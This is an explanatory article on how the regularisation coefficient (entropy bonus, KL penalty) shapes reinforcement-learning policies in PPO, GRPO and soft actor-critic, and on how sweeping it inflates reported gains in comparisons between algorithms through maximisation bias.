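# Sensitivity to the regularisation coefficient in reinforcement learning, and what it does to comparisons between algorithms

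## Regularisation coefficients, and how reinforcement-learning algorithms are compared

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, it comes to favour the actions that earned more reward. Researchers have used the method to train simulated robots, programs that play video games and, more recently, language models, whose actions are the pieces of text they produce. Many of the algorithms optimise a second term alongside the reward, called a regulariser, which may for instance give the program a small bonus for keeping its choices varied. The regularisation coefficient, λ, sets how much the regulariser counts relative to the reward.

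A poor choice of λ can make a good algorithm look bad, which makes published comparisons hard to interpret. If a new algorithm scores higher than an old one, the new algorithm may be better, or its inventors may have searched longer for a good λ for it than for the old one. How much difference can the extra searching make? What would researchers have to report about the values they tried, and how many times they repeated each run, for a reader to tell the two explanations apart? How much computing time and energy does the search use?

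### The regularised objective

A policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. An unregularised algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected return. One training run starts from an untrained policy (with language models, a pretrained one), gives it a fixed amount of practice and leaves behind one trained policy with one score. The regularised objective is

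$$J_\lambda(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \;\pm\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\Omega\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

where s_t is the state at step t and Ω is the regularising term. The sign is plus when Ω measures something the designer wants more of and minus when it measures a cost. At λ = 0 the ordinary objective returns, and as λ grows the best policy by this formula can drift away from the one that earns the most reward.

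In supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, a researcher can hold back part of the data and keep whichever coefficient predicts that part best. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) point out in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement learning has no general equivalent. According to *Optimization and Regularization Under Arbitrary Objectives* (2025), practitioners typically set the coefficient λ themselves rather than infer it from the data.

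The regulariser in the opening example is the entropy bonus, which keeps the policy exploring instead of settling too early on one action. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability: H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a), summed over the actions a. An even choice between two actions has entropy 0.69, a 90/10 split has 0.33, and certainty has 0. With λ = 0.01, an even choice gets a bonus of about 0.007 per step. This is negligible if typical rewards are around 1, but several times larger than the rewards if they are around 0.001, so a λ that suits one task can be badly wrong for another whose rewards are on a different scale. Some algorithms rescale their reward estimates partly for this reason. In *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, Adkins, Bowling and White (2024) list easier tuning of the entropy coefficient (which they call τ) across tasks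 among the claimed benefits of rescaling.

A KL penalty keeps the policy close to a reference policy, such as a language model as it was before reinforcement learning. It penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π_ref(a)), which is zero when the policies match and grows as the trained policy puts more probability on actions that are unlikely under the reference. The entropy bonus is a special case, as *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (2017) explains. If the reference is uniform over K actions, the divergence equals log K − H(π), so subtracting λ times the divergence is the same as adding λ times the entropy, up to a constant. A uniform reference is an odd choice when there are very many actions, a doubt that *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (2019) raises about large action spaces in general. A language model, for example, picks each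 piece of text from tens of thousands of candidates, nearly all of them nonsense in context.

Behaviour regularisation keeps a policy trained on a fixed dataset close to the actions in that dataset. Without it, the algorithm tends to overestimate the value of actions missing from the data, and it cannot gather new experience to correct the error. Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, subtract from each reward a coefficient, α, times the divergence between the learned policy and the one that generated the data. They also test a version that applies the penalty only when updating the policy, not when estimating values. Both versions count as "behaviour regularisation with coefficient α", but there is no particular reason to expect the same α to suit both.

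### PPO and GRPO

Two algorithms come up again and again in this literature. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) comes from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. It collects a batch of experience with the current policy and estimates each action's advantage A, meaning how much better the action turned out than the policy's average in that state. It then makes the better actions more probable. Reusing one batch for many updates can push the policy much too far, so PPO clips the update. With ρ the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, the algorithm maximises the average of

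$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of an action with positive advantage stops increasing the objective once the action is 20% more probable than under the old policy. Implementations often add an entropy bonus.

Schulman and colleagues also tried replacing clipping with a KL penalty that measures divergence from the policy before the update. They write the coefficient λ as β. They say it is hard to find a single β that works across problems, and that the right value may change during learning even within one problem. One of their remedies is to adjust β during training. They halve it when the divergence after an update is less than the target divided by 1.5, and double it when the divergence is more than 1.5 times the target. The experimenter then has to choose the target instead of λ.

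*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) for training language models on mathematics. GRPO replaces PPO's separate value network with a comparison among answers to the same question. The model writes a group of answers to each question, 64 in the original work, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and 16 of the 64 are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so a correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. GRPO then applies the same clipping as PPO.

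The original GRPO also subtracts a KL penalty towards a reference model, with a coefficient (again β) of 0.04. When all 64 answers to a question are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero, so only the penalty can change the model on that question. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) keeps the penalty in its statement of GRPO, while *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) leaves it out, which amounts to λ = 0. "GRPO baselines" in different papers may therefore maximise different objectives.

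### What a comparison consists of

A hyperparameter is a value that a person fixes before training and the algorithm does not learn. Examples include λ, the learning rate, PPO's ε and the number of answers in a GRPO group. Adkins and colleagues counted 16 hyperparameters in DQN, a 2015 algorithm for Atari games, and 25 in its successor Rainbow, excluding those that set the shape of the network. A setting is one choice of values for all the hyperparameters that the researcher tunes, and a sweep trains the same algorithm at many settings.

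Wu and colleagues had noticed in early trials that the learning rate and the strength of the regulariser both mattered a good deal, so they searched six values of one and five of the other for every variant of their algorithm on every simulated robot. With four robots and five datasets for each, these 30 settings require 600 training runs per variant, before any repeats.

Repeats are necessary because runs that differ only in their seed can perform very differently. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the network's initial weights and chance events in the simulated world. Patterson and colleagues compare a setting to a subspecies of rat and each run to an individual animal, since one rat is not enough to judge a subspecies. In one of their examples, DQN on a small navigation task fails badly in about 5% of runs. A researcher who does ten runs has roughly a 60%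 chance of seeing no failures, and will then overstate the average performance and understate its spread.

The baseline, the existing algorithm that the new one is supposed to beat, needs tuning too. Patterson and colleagues show a new agent that looks much better than a freely available DQN on a simulated moon landing. The DQN was running with default values that its developers had tuned for another task, and it improved greatly once retuned. The tuning budget is the number of settings, runs or test episodes that researchers use to choose the setting they report. If the new algorithm and the baseline get different tuning budgets, the resulting difference in performance can be mistaken for a difference between the algorithms themselves.

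The original PPO experiments are a good example because Schulman and colleagues reported scores for eleven settings, including the weak ones. They tested each setting on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three seeds per task. They rescaled the scores on each task so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, then averaged them over each setting's 21 runs.

| Variant | Values tried | Average score at each value |
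|---|---|---|
| Clipping | ε = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.76, 0.82, 0.70 |
| KL penalty, λ adjusted during training | target = 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.68, 0.74, 0.71 |
| KL penalty, fixed λ | λ = 0.3, 1, 3, 10 | 0.62, 0.71, 0.72, 0.69 |
| Neither | – | −0.39 |

With the best tested coefficient for each method, clipping scores 0.10 higher than the fixed penalty. The gap would have been 0.20 if the penalty had been tested only at λ = 0.3. If clipping had been tested only at ε = 0.3, it would have scored 0.70, below the penalty's 0.72 at λ = 3. Clipping is probably the better method on these tasks, since two of its three settings scored higher than everything else in the table. But the size of its advantage depends on which values were tested, and with three seeds per task and no error bars, it is unclear how much the smaller differences mean.

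### Scores, intervals and rankings

Raw returns differ enormously between tasks, so researchers convert them to normalised scores before averaging. The usual formula, here as Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) use it in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, is

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}}$$

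If a random policy earns 200 on some task and the expert 3,200, a return of 2,000 is normalised to 0.6. Normalised scores from different papers are often not comparable, because the papers use different reference points. Atari studies usually take an average human player as the upper point, the PPO experiments took the best result obtained, and Adkins and colleagues use the 5th and 95th percentiles of all the scores they observed on a task as the lower and upper points. Omi and colleagues use whatever policy produced the dataset as the "expert", so a score of 1 can mean only matching a half-trained policy.

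A single game can dominate the plain mean of normalised scores across a whole suite. On the Atari game James Bond, for example, two well-known algorithms score above 50, where 1 is human level. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommended two replacements, which many later studies have adopted. The interquartile mean (IQM) discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. The optimality gap is the average shortfall from a target score, usually 1, with scores above the target counted as no shortfall.

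For example, the eight scores 0.0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 1.0 and 4.6 have a mean of 1.0, which suggests expert-level performance, though only two of them reach it. The IQM drops the lowest two and highest two scores and averages the other four, giving 0.55. The scores fall short of 1 by 1.0, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4, 0.1, 0 and 0, and the optimality gap is the mean of these shortfalls, 0.45. A higher IQM is better, as is a lower optimality gap.

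The IQM hides catastrophic failures. Patterson and colleagues saw occasional DQN runs on the moon-landing task fly off into space, and an IQM over runs of that one task would discard those runs. They think the IQM makes most sense across a collection of tasks, where some are trivially easy and others nearly impossible. The optimality gap includes the failures, and the two measures can rank the same algorithms differently.

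Any such average comes from a limited number of runs, and a bootstrap confidence interval estimates how much it might have differed with other seeds. The procedure randomly draws, with replacement, a new set of the same size from the existing runs and computes the average again. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the range between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results. For a suite of tasks, Agarwal and colleagues advise drawing separately within each task, which keeps every task's weight constant. They checked the method against a large pool of runs and found the intervals reliable from about ten runs per task, but too narrow with three. Taking more resamples does not make up for having too few runs. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025), for example, uses 50,000 resamples for its Atari intervals, but only three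 runs per game. The interval also reflects only the variation between seeds at the reported setting, so it does not account for other settings that the researchers tried and discarded.

Often it matters more whether tuning changes the order of the algorithms than whether it changes their scores. Kendall's τ (unrelated to the τ that some authors use for a coefficient) measures how far two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of algorithms that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose four algorithms rank A, B, C, D with their default values and B, A, D, C after tuning. The rankings disagree on two of the six pairs (A against B and C against D) and agree on the other four, so τ = (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0 on average. τ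 does not depend on the size of the score differences, so two algorithms that swap places over a difference of 0.001 lower it as much as two that swap over a difference of 0.5.

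## Theory: what the coefficient does to the learned behaviour

The simplest task that can include an entropy bonus is a single decision, in which the agent picks one action, receives its reward and stops. The best policy for this task has an exact formula, which shows most of the effects that the coefficient λ has in longer tasks.

### A single decision

The objective is the average reward plus λ times the entropy:

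$$J_\lambda(\pi)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a)\;-\;\lambda\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$$

Take as a candidate the policy p(a) = exp(r(a)/λ)/Z, where Z is the sum of exp(r(a)/λ) over all actions and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(a) = λ log p(a) + λ log Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves

$$J_\lambda(\pi)=\lambda\log Z-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)$$

The first term is the same for every policy, and the divergence is smallest when π equals p, so p is the best policy:

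$$\pi(a)\;\propto\;\exp\!\big(r(a)/\lambda\big)$$

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) call this the softmax optimal policy in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, and write λ as τ. If a KL penalty replaces the entropy bonus, the same steps give π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/λ).

Under the entropy bonus, an action whose reward is higher than another's by Δ is exp(Δ/λ) times as likely to be chosen. A difference of λ makes the better action about 2.7 times as likely, and a difference of 10λ makes it about 22,000 times as likely. The table gives the probability of the right action when it earns 1 and every wrong action earns 0.

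| λ | Entropy bonus, 1 wrong action | Entropy bonus, 1,000 wrong actions | KL penalty, reference is right 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.957 | 0.9998 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.003 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.001 | 0.22 |

With 1,000 wrong actions, each one is less likely than the right action, but together they are more likely than it unless λ is small. The right action gets about half of the probability when λ = 1/log n, where n is the number of wrong actions. This value of λ is 0.43 for ten wrong actions, 0.145 for a thousand and 0.092 for fifty thousand, which is roughly the number of tokens a language model chooses from.

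Under a KL penalty, the reward multiplies the reference policy's odds of choosing the right action by exp(1/λ). The learned policy therefore depends on how much probability the reference already gives that action, and the number of wrong actions has no separate effect. This means a suitable λ depends on how good the reference model already is at the task.

### Reward scale

Multiplying every reward by a positive constant c turns exp(r/λ) into exp(cr/λ), which is the same as dividing λ by c. This also holds for tasks with many steps, since c factors out of the whole objective. Without a regulariser, rescaling the rewards would not change the best policy. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) drops λ, which it calls α, from most of its equations because dividing the rewards by it has the same effect.

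With λ = 0.1 and rewards of 1 and 0, the policy chooses the better of two actions with probability 0.99995. If the rewards are 0.01 and 0, the probability is 0.52, the same as with λ = 10 in the table. The same λ therefore affects two algorithms differently if only one of them rescales its rewards internally.

GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, so multiplying all rewards by ten changes nothing. But the strength of the KL penalty then depends on how hard each question is. When half of a group's 64 answers are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, and a correct answer's advantage exceeds a wrong one's by 2. When only one answer is correct, the standard deviation is 0.124 and the difference is 8. A fixed λ is therefore four times weaker relative to the reward on the harder question.

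### How much return the entropy bonus can cost

In a task with many steps, the softmax formula still holds, but with Q(s, a) in place of the immediate reward. Q includes the reward for the action and the discounted rewards and entropy bonuses that follow. The bonus raises the value of a state that leaves many good options open, and the policy may give up some reward to get there.

Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019), in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, put a limit on this loss. They show that if the regularising term always lies between L and U, the best policy for the regularised objective earns at most (U − L)/(1 − γ) less than the best policy overall. Entropy lies between 0 and log|A|, where |A| is the number of actions, so the bound for an entropy bonus is

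$$0\;\le\;V^*-V^{\pi_\lambda}\;\le\;\frac{\lambda\log|A|}{1-\gamma}$$

Here V* is the highest possible expected return, and V^{π_λ} is the return, without the bonuses, of π_λ, the policy that maximises the regularised objective. Müller and Cayci (2024) prove the bound in a few lines in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*. They write the bonus as a penalty for departing from a uniform policy. On the penalised objective, π_λ scores at least as well as the policy that achieves V*, and its own penalty cannot be negative. Its return therefore falls short of V* by at most the penalty on the policy that achieves V*, which is at most λ log|A| per step.

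The result assumes a finite set of states and actions (Geist and colleagues say it extends further), a bounded regulariser, and an algorithm that finds the regularised optimum. It does not directly apply to a robot whose joint forces can take any value in a range, because the entropy of a continuous distribution has no lower bound.

With four actions, rewards between 0 and 1 per step and γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. The entropy bonus reduces the return by at most 1.4 at λ = 0.01 and at most 14 at λ = 0.1. At λ = 1 the bound is 139, which is higher than the highest possible return and so gives no useful limit on the loss.

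The actual loss is often far smaller than the bound. In the two-action example at λ = 0.1, the bound allows a loss of 0.069, but the actual loss is 0.00005. Müller and Cayci prove that for small λ the loss shrinks roughly like exp(−Δ/λ), where Δ is the smallest amount of return that a single suboptimal action gives up. They also prove a lower bound that matches this up to less important factors. In the two-action example, where Δ is 1, halving λ from 0.2 to 0.1 cuts the loss from 0.7% to 0.005%. The loss is negligible while λ is well below Δ and climbs steeply as λ approaches it, so a sweep that tries λ = 0.01, 0.1 and 1 could jump from a negligible loss to a severe one. The theorem does not help much in choosing λ, because computing Δ requires knowing the best policy.

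All of these losses are for a policy that samples its actions from its probabilities. In the single-decision example, always taking the most likely action gives the right choice at every λ in the table, even λ = 10. Haarnoja and colleagues found on one simulated robot that the policy's average action earned more reward than sampled actions. If one paper evaluates an algorithm with sampled actions and another evaluates the same algorithm without sampling, they could well report different best values of λ.

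### Penalties towards the previous policy

PPO's KL penalty, unlike GRPO's, has a reference that moves with every update. In the single-decision problem, each such update multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/λ) and then rescales them to add up to 1. After k updates the result is

$$\pi_k(a)\;\propto\;\pi_0(a)\exp\!\big(k\,r(a)/\lambda\big)$$

Ten updates at λ = 1 have the same effect as one update at λ = 0.1. With enough updates, the policy converges on the best action whatever λ is, so λ affects how fast the policy learns but not which policy it converges to. Geist and colleagues propose this kind of penalty for long tasks because they want to regularise the updates without changing the original optimum.

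Müller and Cayci prove a related result about fixed references for an idealised form of natural policy gradient, a training method that measures the size of each update by how much the policy's behaviour changes. After training from π_ref for a time t without any regulariser, the policy is exactly the one that is best under a KL penalty towards π_ref with λ = 1/t, so stopping early is equivalent to adding a penalty. This is only suggestive for real algorithms, but it is a reason to expect the best λ to depend on how long the training runs are.

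### Why the best λ is often above zero

So far a smaller λ has always looked at least as good as a larger one, and it would be the right choice if training always found the optimum. But training has a limited number of steps, and an unregularised policy can spend nearly all of them stuck.

Mei and colleagues analyse softmax policy gradient, a basic method that keeps a score for each action, turns the scores into probabilities, and adjusts them in the direction that increases the average reward. Each step changes an action's score in proportion to

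$$\pi(a)\,\big(r(a)-\bar r\big)$$

where r̄ is the current average reward. The factor π(a) causes the trouble, because an excellent action with a tiny probability hardly moves.

They give an example with three actions whose rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. A run that starts with probabilities 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94 is close to optimal after 100 steps. One that starts at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94 needs more than 7,000 steps to escape the second-best action. This is because each action's score changes in proportion to its probability times the gap between its reward and the average reward. At the second starting point the average reward is 0.149, so the first action's score rises in proportion to 0.01 × 0.851 = 0.0085 and the second's in proportion to 0.05 × 0.751 = 0.038. The second action soon has most of the probability, which raises the average reward to nearly 0.9. The best action is then only 0.1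 better than average and still has very little probability, so its score rises slowly.

This can be much worse in longer tasks. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) describes constructed problems on which the method eventually converges, but takes exponentially many steps or more to get within even a constant distance of the best return.

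An entropy bonus keeps every action's probability above some minimum. Mei and colleagues prove that the shortfall in return after t steps shrinks no faster than 1/t without the bonus, and that the policy approaches the softmax optimum exponentially fast with it. Their analysis assumes exact gradients and a table of states and actions, so noise does not cause the difference.

The speed of convergence also depends on λ. For a single decision, their theorem guarantees that each step multiplies the distance to the softmax optimum by at most 1 − ληm, where η is the learning rate and m is the smallest probability the policy gives to any action. With rewards of 1 and 0 and the largest learning rate the theorem allows, 1/λ, m is 0.27 near the optimum at λ = 1, and the bound halves about every two steps. At λ = 0.1, m is 0.00005 and the bound takes some 15,000 steps to halve, though actual convergence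 may be faster. However, the optimum at λ = 1 picks the wrong action 27% of the time. With a limited training budget, the best final return will often come from an intermediate λ.

One can try to get both benefits by starting with a large λ and reducing it. Mei and colleagues consider switching the bonus off after a first phase, and also shrinking λ in proportion to 1/log t. Their results are for single decisions, and are only partial for the shrinking version. Either approach requires choosing a schedule instead of a single number.

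Mei and colleagues see the entropy bonus mainly as an aid to optimisation. They accept the usual explanation that it helps by encouraging exploration, but point out that the randomness it adds does not depend on what the agent is uncertain about.

Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018) tested the optimisation explanation in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*. Their first task was a 5 × 5 grid with a good reward in one corner and a worse one in another. They computed gradients exactly, so failures could not come from noisy estimates. About 25% of runs from random starting points still settled on the worse reward, but none did with an entropy bonus that shrank during training. They also calculated the return of policies on a straight line between a good solution and a bad one, and found that returns partway along the line were lower than at either end. Under the regularised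 objective with more random policies, a smooth path connected the two solutions.

They also trained simulated robots, using a policy that adds random noise of a fixed size σ to its chosen action. Here they varied σ directly instead of λ, since the entropy of such a policy depends only on σ. They tested the trained policies with the noise turned off. On Hopper (a one-legged robot) and Walker (two-legged), policies trained with σ above 0.1 ended with 2 to 8 times the reward of those trained at σ = 0.1. On HalfCheetah, a third robot, all noise levels ended with about the same reward. The authors say they would have reached a different conclusion about entropy if they had looked only at Hopper and Walker. They caution that five seeds per setting is too few for fine comparisons, but the differences on Hopper and Walker are large.

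The best learning rate on Hopper and Walker was ten times higher at σ = 1 than at σ = 0.1. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to a smoother objective, on which large steps are less likely to go wrong. A sweep over entropy with the learning rate fixed at a value suited to low entropy would therefore understate the benefit of higher entropy. The same applies to a sweep over λ, to the extent that a larger λ makes the policy more random.

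Haarnoja and colleagues found that both too much and too little entropy regularisation hurt soft actor-critic, their robot-control algorithm, which maximises reward plus entropy and reuses old experience. They varied the scale of the rewards on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. Scaling the rewards is equivalent to scaling 1/λ. With small rewards, the policy became nearly uniform and ignored the task. With large rewards, it learned quickly at first, then became almost deterministic and got stuck. The best scale was in the middle and differed between tasks, as the best λ also tends to in larger sweeps. The reward scale was the only hyperparameter they had to tune for each task.

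### Choosing the entropy instead of λ

In a follow-up, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, tried to remove this last piece of tuning. They argue that no fixed λ is likely to be right, because the size of the rewards differs between tasks and also changes during training as the policy improves. Instead, they fix a minimum average entropy, H̄, and look for the policy with the highest return that meets it:

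$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\big]\ge\bar H\ \text{ for every } t$$

The requirement applies to the average over states, so the policy can be decisive where one action is clearly best and more random where several are about equally good.

The standard way to solve such a problem is to attach a multiplier to the constraint. For a single decision this gives

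$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;\max_\pi\;\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]+\lambda\big(H(\pi)-\bar H\big)$$

If the entropy is below the target, the bracket is negative and a larger λ makes the whole expression smaller, so the minimisation pushes λ up. If the entropy is above the target, it pushes λ down. For any given λ, the inner problem is the usual one with an entropy bonus, since λH̄ does not depend on the policy. The multiplier is therefore the regularisation coefficient, and the algorithm can learn it by taking small steps:

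$$\lambda\;\leftarrow\;\lambda-\eta\,\big(H(\pi)-\bar H\big)$$

Suppose two actions have rewards 1 and 0, and λ is adjusted to reach a target entropy of 0.325, the entropy of a 90/10 split. At λ = 1 the better action has probability 0.73 and the entropy is 0.58, which is too high, so λ falls. It settles at 1/log 9 = 0.455, where the odds are exactly 9 to 1. If the rewards are 100 times larger, λ settles at 45.5 and the policy is the same, although at a fixed step size λ may take longer to get there.

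The target entropy still has to be chosen, as the target did for PPO's adjustable KL penalty, and its meaning depends on the task. At an entropy of 0.325, a policy picks the wrong action 10% of the time if there are two actions, but only about 3% of the time if there are one right action and 1,000 wrong ones, because mistakes spread over many actions add more entropy. When one action is clearly best in every state, a policy that samples its actions must make some mistakes to meet any target above zero, however large the rewards are.

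The derivation solves for the best policy exactly before each change to λ, while the practical algorithm alternates between one small step on the policy and one on λ. The convergence theory for partial steps assumes convexity, which neural networks do not have, and Haarnoja and colleagues rely on experiments to support the method. On simulated robots, with five seeds each, they compared the automatic version with one whose fixed λ they had tuned separately for each task. The automatic version worked well on all the tasks, and they conclude that it effectively removes the need to tune λ. Some methods for training language models also adjust λ to bring the entropy towards a target.

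### When some randomness is the aim

*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks in which the program must avoid failure states, such as falling off a cliff, as well as earn a high return. In a state with k safe actions, meaning actions after which it can still avoid failure forever, a safe policy has entropy of at most log k. Beside a cliff, where one of four moves is fatal, the limit is log 3 = 1.10, compared with log 4 = 1.39 in the open. Each step along the edge can therefore earn up to 0.29λ less entropy bonus than a step in the open, so a larger λ pushes the preferred route further from the edge.

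In Massiani and colleagues' cliff example, raising λ (their α) moved the most likely path away from the drop and made the trip to the target longer. In their experiments on small tasks and standard benchmarks, policies that kept more safe actions open generally also stayed safe when random disturbances to their actions were stronger than in training. The researchers therefore describe λ as an adjustable robustness parameter. The robustness is an experimental finding, but they prove that ordinary training with a large enough penalty for failure leads to the same most likely actions as a strict ban on failure, so standard algorithms can use the effect.

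Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give a more formal account of robustness to changes in the rewards. For a given policy, the average reward plus an entropy bonus equals, up to a constant, the lowest average reward that an adversary could force by altering the rewards within certain limits. A larger λ widens the limits. (They prove the widening for a bonus on the variety of states the program visits, and say that the ordinary entropy bonus appears to behave similarly.)

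They also prove that no entropy bonus has an exact equivalent of this kind for changes in how the environment responds to actions. For someone who mainly wants to avoid bad outcomes, entropy regularisation can make performance arbitrarily worse. Random disturbances to a robot's actions change how the environment responds, so the cliff results have no general guarantee. The cliff results are still compatible with the theorem because they concern avoiding failure states, not the worst-case return.

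The best λ for the cliff task therefore depends on the test. If the evaluation adds noise to the actions and counts falls, a policy trained with a larger λ may score higher. If it adds no noise and measures only how quickly the agent reaches the target, the same policy scores lower because it takes a longer route.

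## Statistics: how choosing the best coefficient produces apparent gains

Theory rarely gives a usable formula for the best λ, so researchers try several values and report the one that scored highest. This biases comparisons in favour of the regulariser, even when it has no effect.

### A comparison the regulariser cannot lose

Suppose a researcher adds an entropy bonus to an existing algorithm and tries coefficients λ = 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, where λ = 0 is the baseline. If the researcher reports the best of the five scores for the new algorithm and the λ = 0 score for the baseline, the new algorithm can at worst tie, and it will usually appear better even if the bonus has no real benefit.

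Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, study the same situation for optimisers, the rules that update a network's weights. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) steps in the direction that reduces the error. Momentum adds a fraction of the previous step. When that fraction is 0, momentum is the same as SGD, so perfectly tuned momentum cannot do worse than perfectly tuned SGD. In their experiments on images and text, no optimiser did worse than its own special cases, within the error bars. They conclude that a general method that does worse than its special case probably needs more tuning. Likewise, if a regularised algorithm does worse than its own λ = 0 version, this suggests that the sweep included no small values of λ or that the learning rate was badly chosen.

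The inequality is true of the best performance each method can reach, so finding that the regularised version did at least as well is not evidence for the regulariser. The evidence has to come from the size of the gain, which noise inflates.

### The size of the illusion

Suppose the true average score is 60 at every λ, so the regulariser has no effect. If single runs have a standard deviation of 10 and each setting gets three seeds, the average for each setting has a standard deviation of 10/√3 ≈ 5.8. Some averages will be above 60 by luck and some below, and the researcher keeps the highest.

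If the scores follow a normal distribution, the expected excess is

$$\text{bias} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}\,d_n$$

where σ is the standard deviation of single runs, N the number of seeds per setting, and d_n the expected maximum of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. d_n is 1.16 for five draws and 1.87 for twenty. The table gives the score that the researcher can expect to report.

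| Settings tried | 3 seeds each | 10 seeds each | 30 seeds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 5 | 66.7 | 63.7 | 62.1 |
| 20 | 70.8 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| 100 | 74.5 | 67.9 | 64.6 |

With five settings and three seeds, the useless regulariser appears to gain 6.7 points on average, and a value other than λ = 0 scores highest four times in five. With ten seeds, the gain falls to 3.7 points. The bias grows slowly with the number of settings, but it shrinks slowly with the number of seeds, since halving it takes four times as many seeds.

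Confidence intervals do not solve the problem if the researcher computes them only for the best-scoring setting. A correct 95% interval lies entirely above the true value 2.5% of the time. With twenty settings that all have a true value of 60, the chance that at least one interval lies entirely above 60 is about 40%. Extra seeds make the false gain smaller but do not change this chance.

Patterson and colleagues call this maximisation bias. If G is the score of one run at setting h and Ḡ_h is the average over the runs at that setting, then

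$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_h \bar G_h\big]\;\ge\;\max_h \mathbb{E}\big[G \mid h\big]$$

A researcher who reports only the score from the best coefficient can raise that score by trying more coefficients, without changing the algorithm. This bias can also hurt a new method. If the baseline gets the larger sweep, its inflated score may lead researchers to discard a useful method.

The example is a bad case because all the settings are equally good. If one λ is far better than the rest, it wins nearly every time, and its score has little bias. The bias matters most when the true differences are small compared with the noise, which is also when a paper's claim is hardest to check. Unequal noise makes this bias worse, because a setting with erratic results is more likely to get a high average by luck. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune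 Them*, found that some of the best single runs came from unstable settings whose typical run was poor. σ varies between tasks and needs to be measured separately for language models.

### Selection on fresh seeds

The usual remedy is to pick the best setting from the sweep, then run it again with seeds that played no part in the choice. In the example, the rerun scores 60 on average and the apparent gain disappears. *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, tunes with 200 trials whose seed numbers start at 100,000, so that they cannot overlap with the seeds used for the final results.

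The baseline needs fresh runs as well. When λ = 0 does not win the sweep, its runs were on average slightly unlucky, with an expected score of 58.3, so comparing that score with the winner's rerun would still show a false gain of 1.7 points. It is worse to report the new method's score on its tuning seeds and the baseline's on fresh ones. Eimer and colleagues warn against this, and add that papers seldom make clear which seeds they used.

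Their own experiments show how large the gap can be. They tuned PPO on Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum, with a total budget of ten full training runs, and then tested the chosen settings on ten new seeds. Lower scores are better. DEHB, a search tool that drops weak settings after short trial runs, found settings that scored 71 on a single tuning seed and 341 on the test seeds. Using five tuning seeds did not help, with scores of 79 in tuning and 465 in testing. Random search with three tuning seeds did better, scoring 88 in tuning and 99 in testing. DEHB's gaps are far larger than the formula above would give for mild, normally distributed noise, probably because runs on such tasks tend either to succeed or to fail outright, so one lucky seed can make a setting that usually fails look good.

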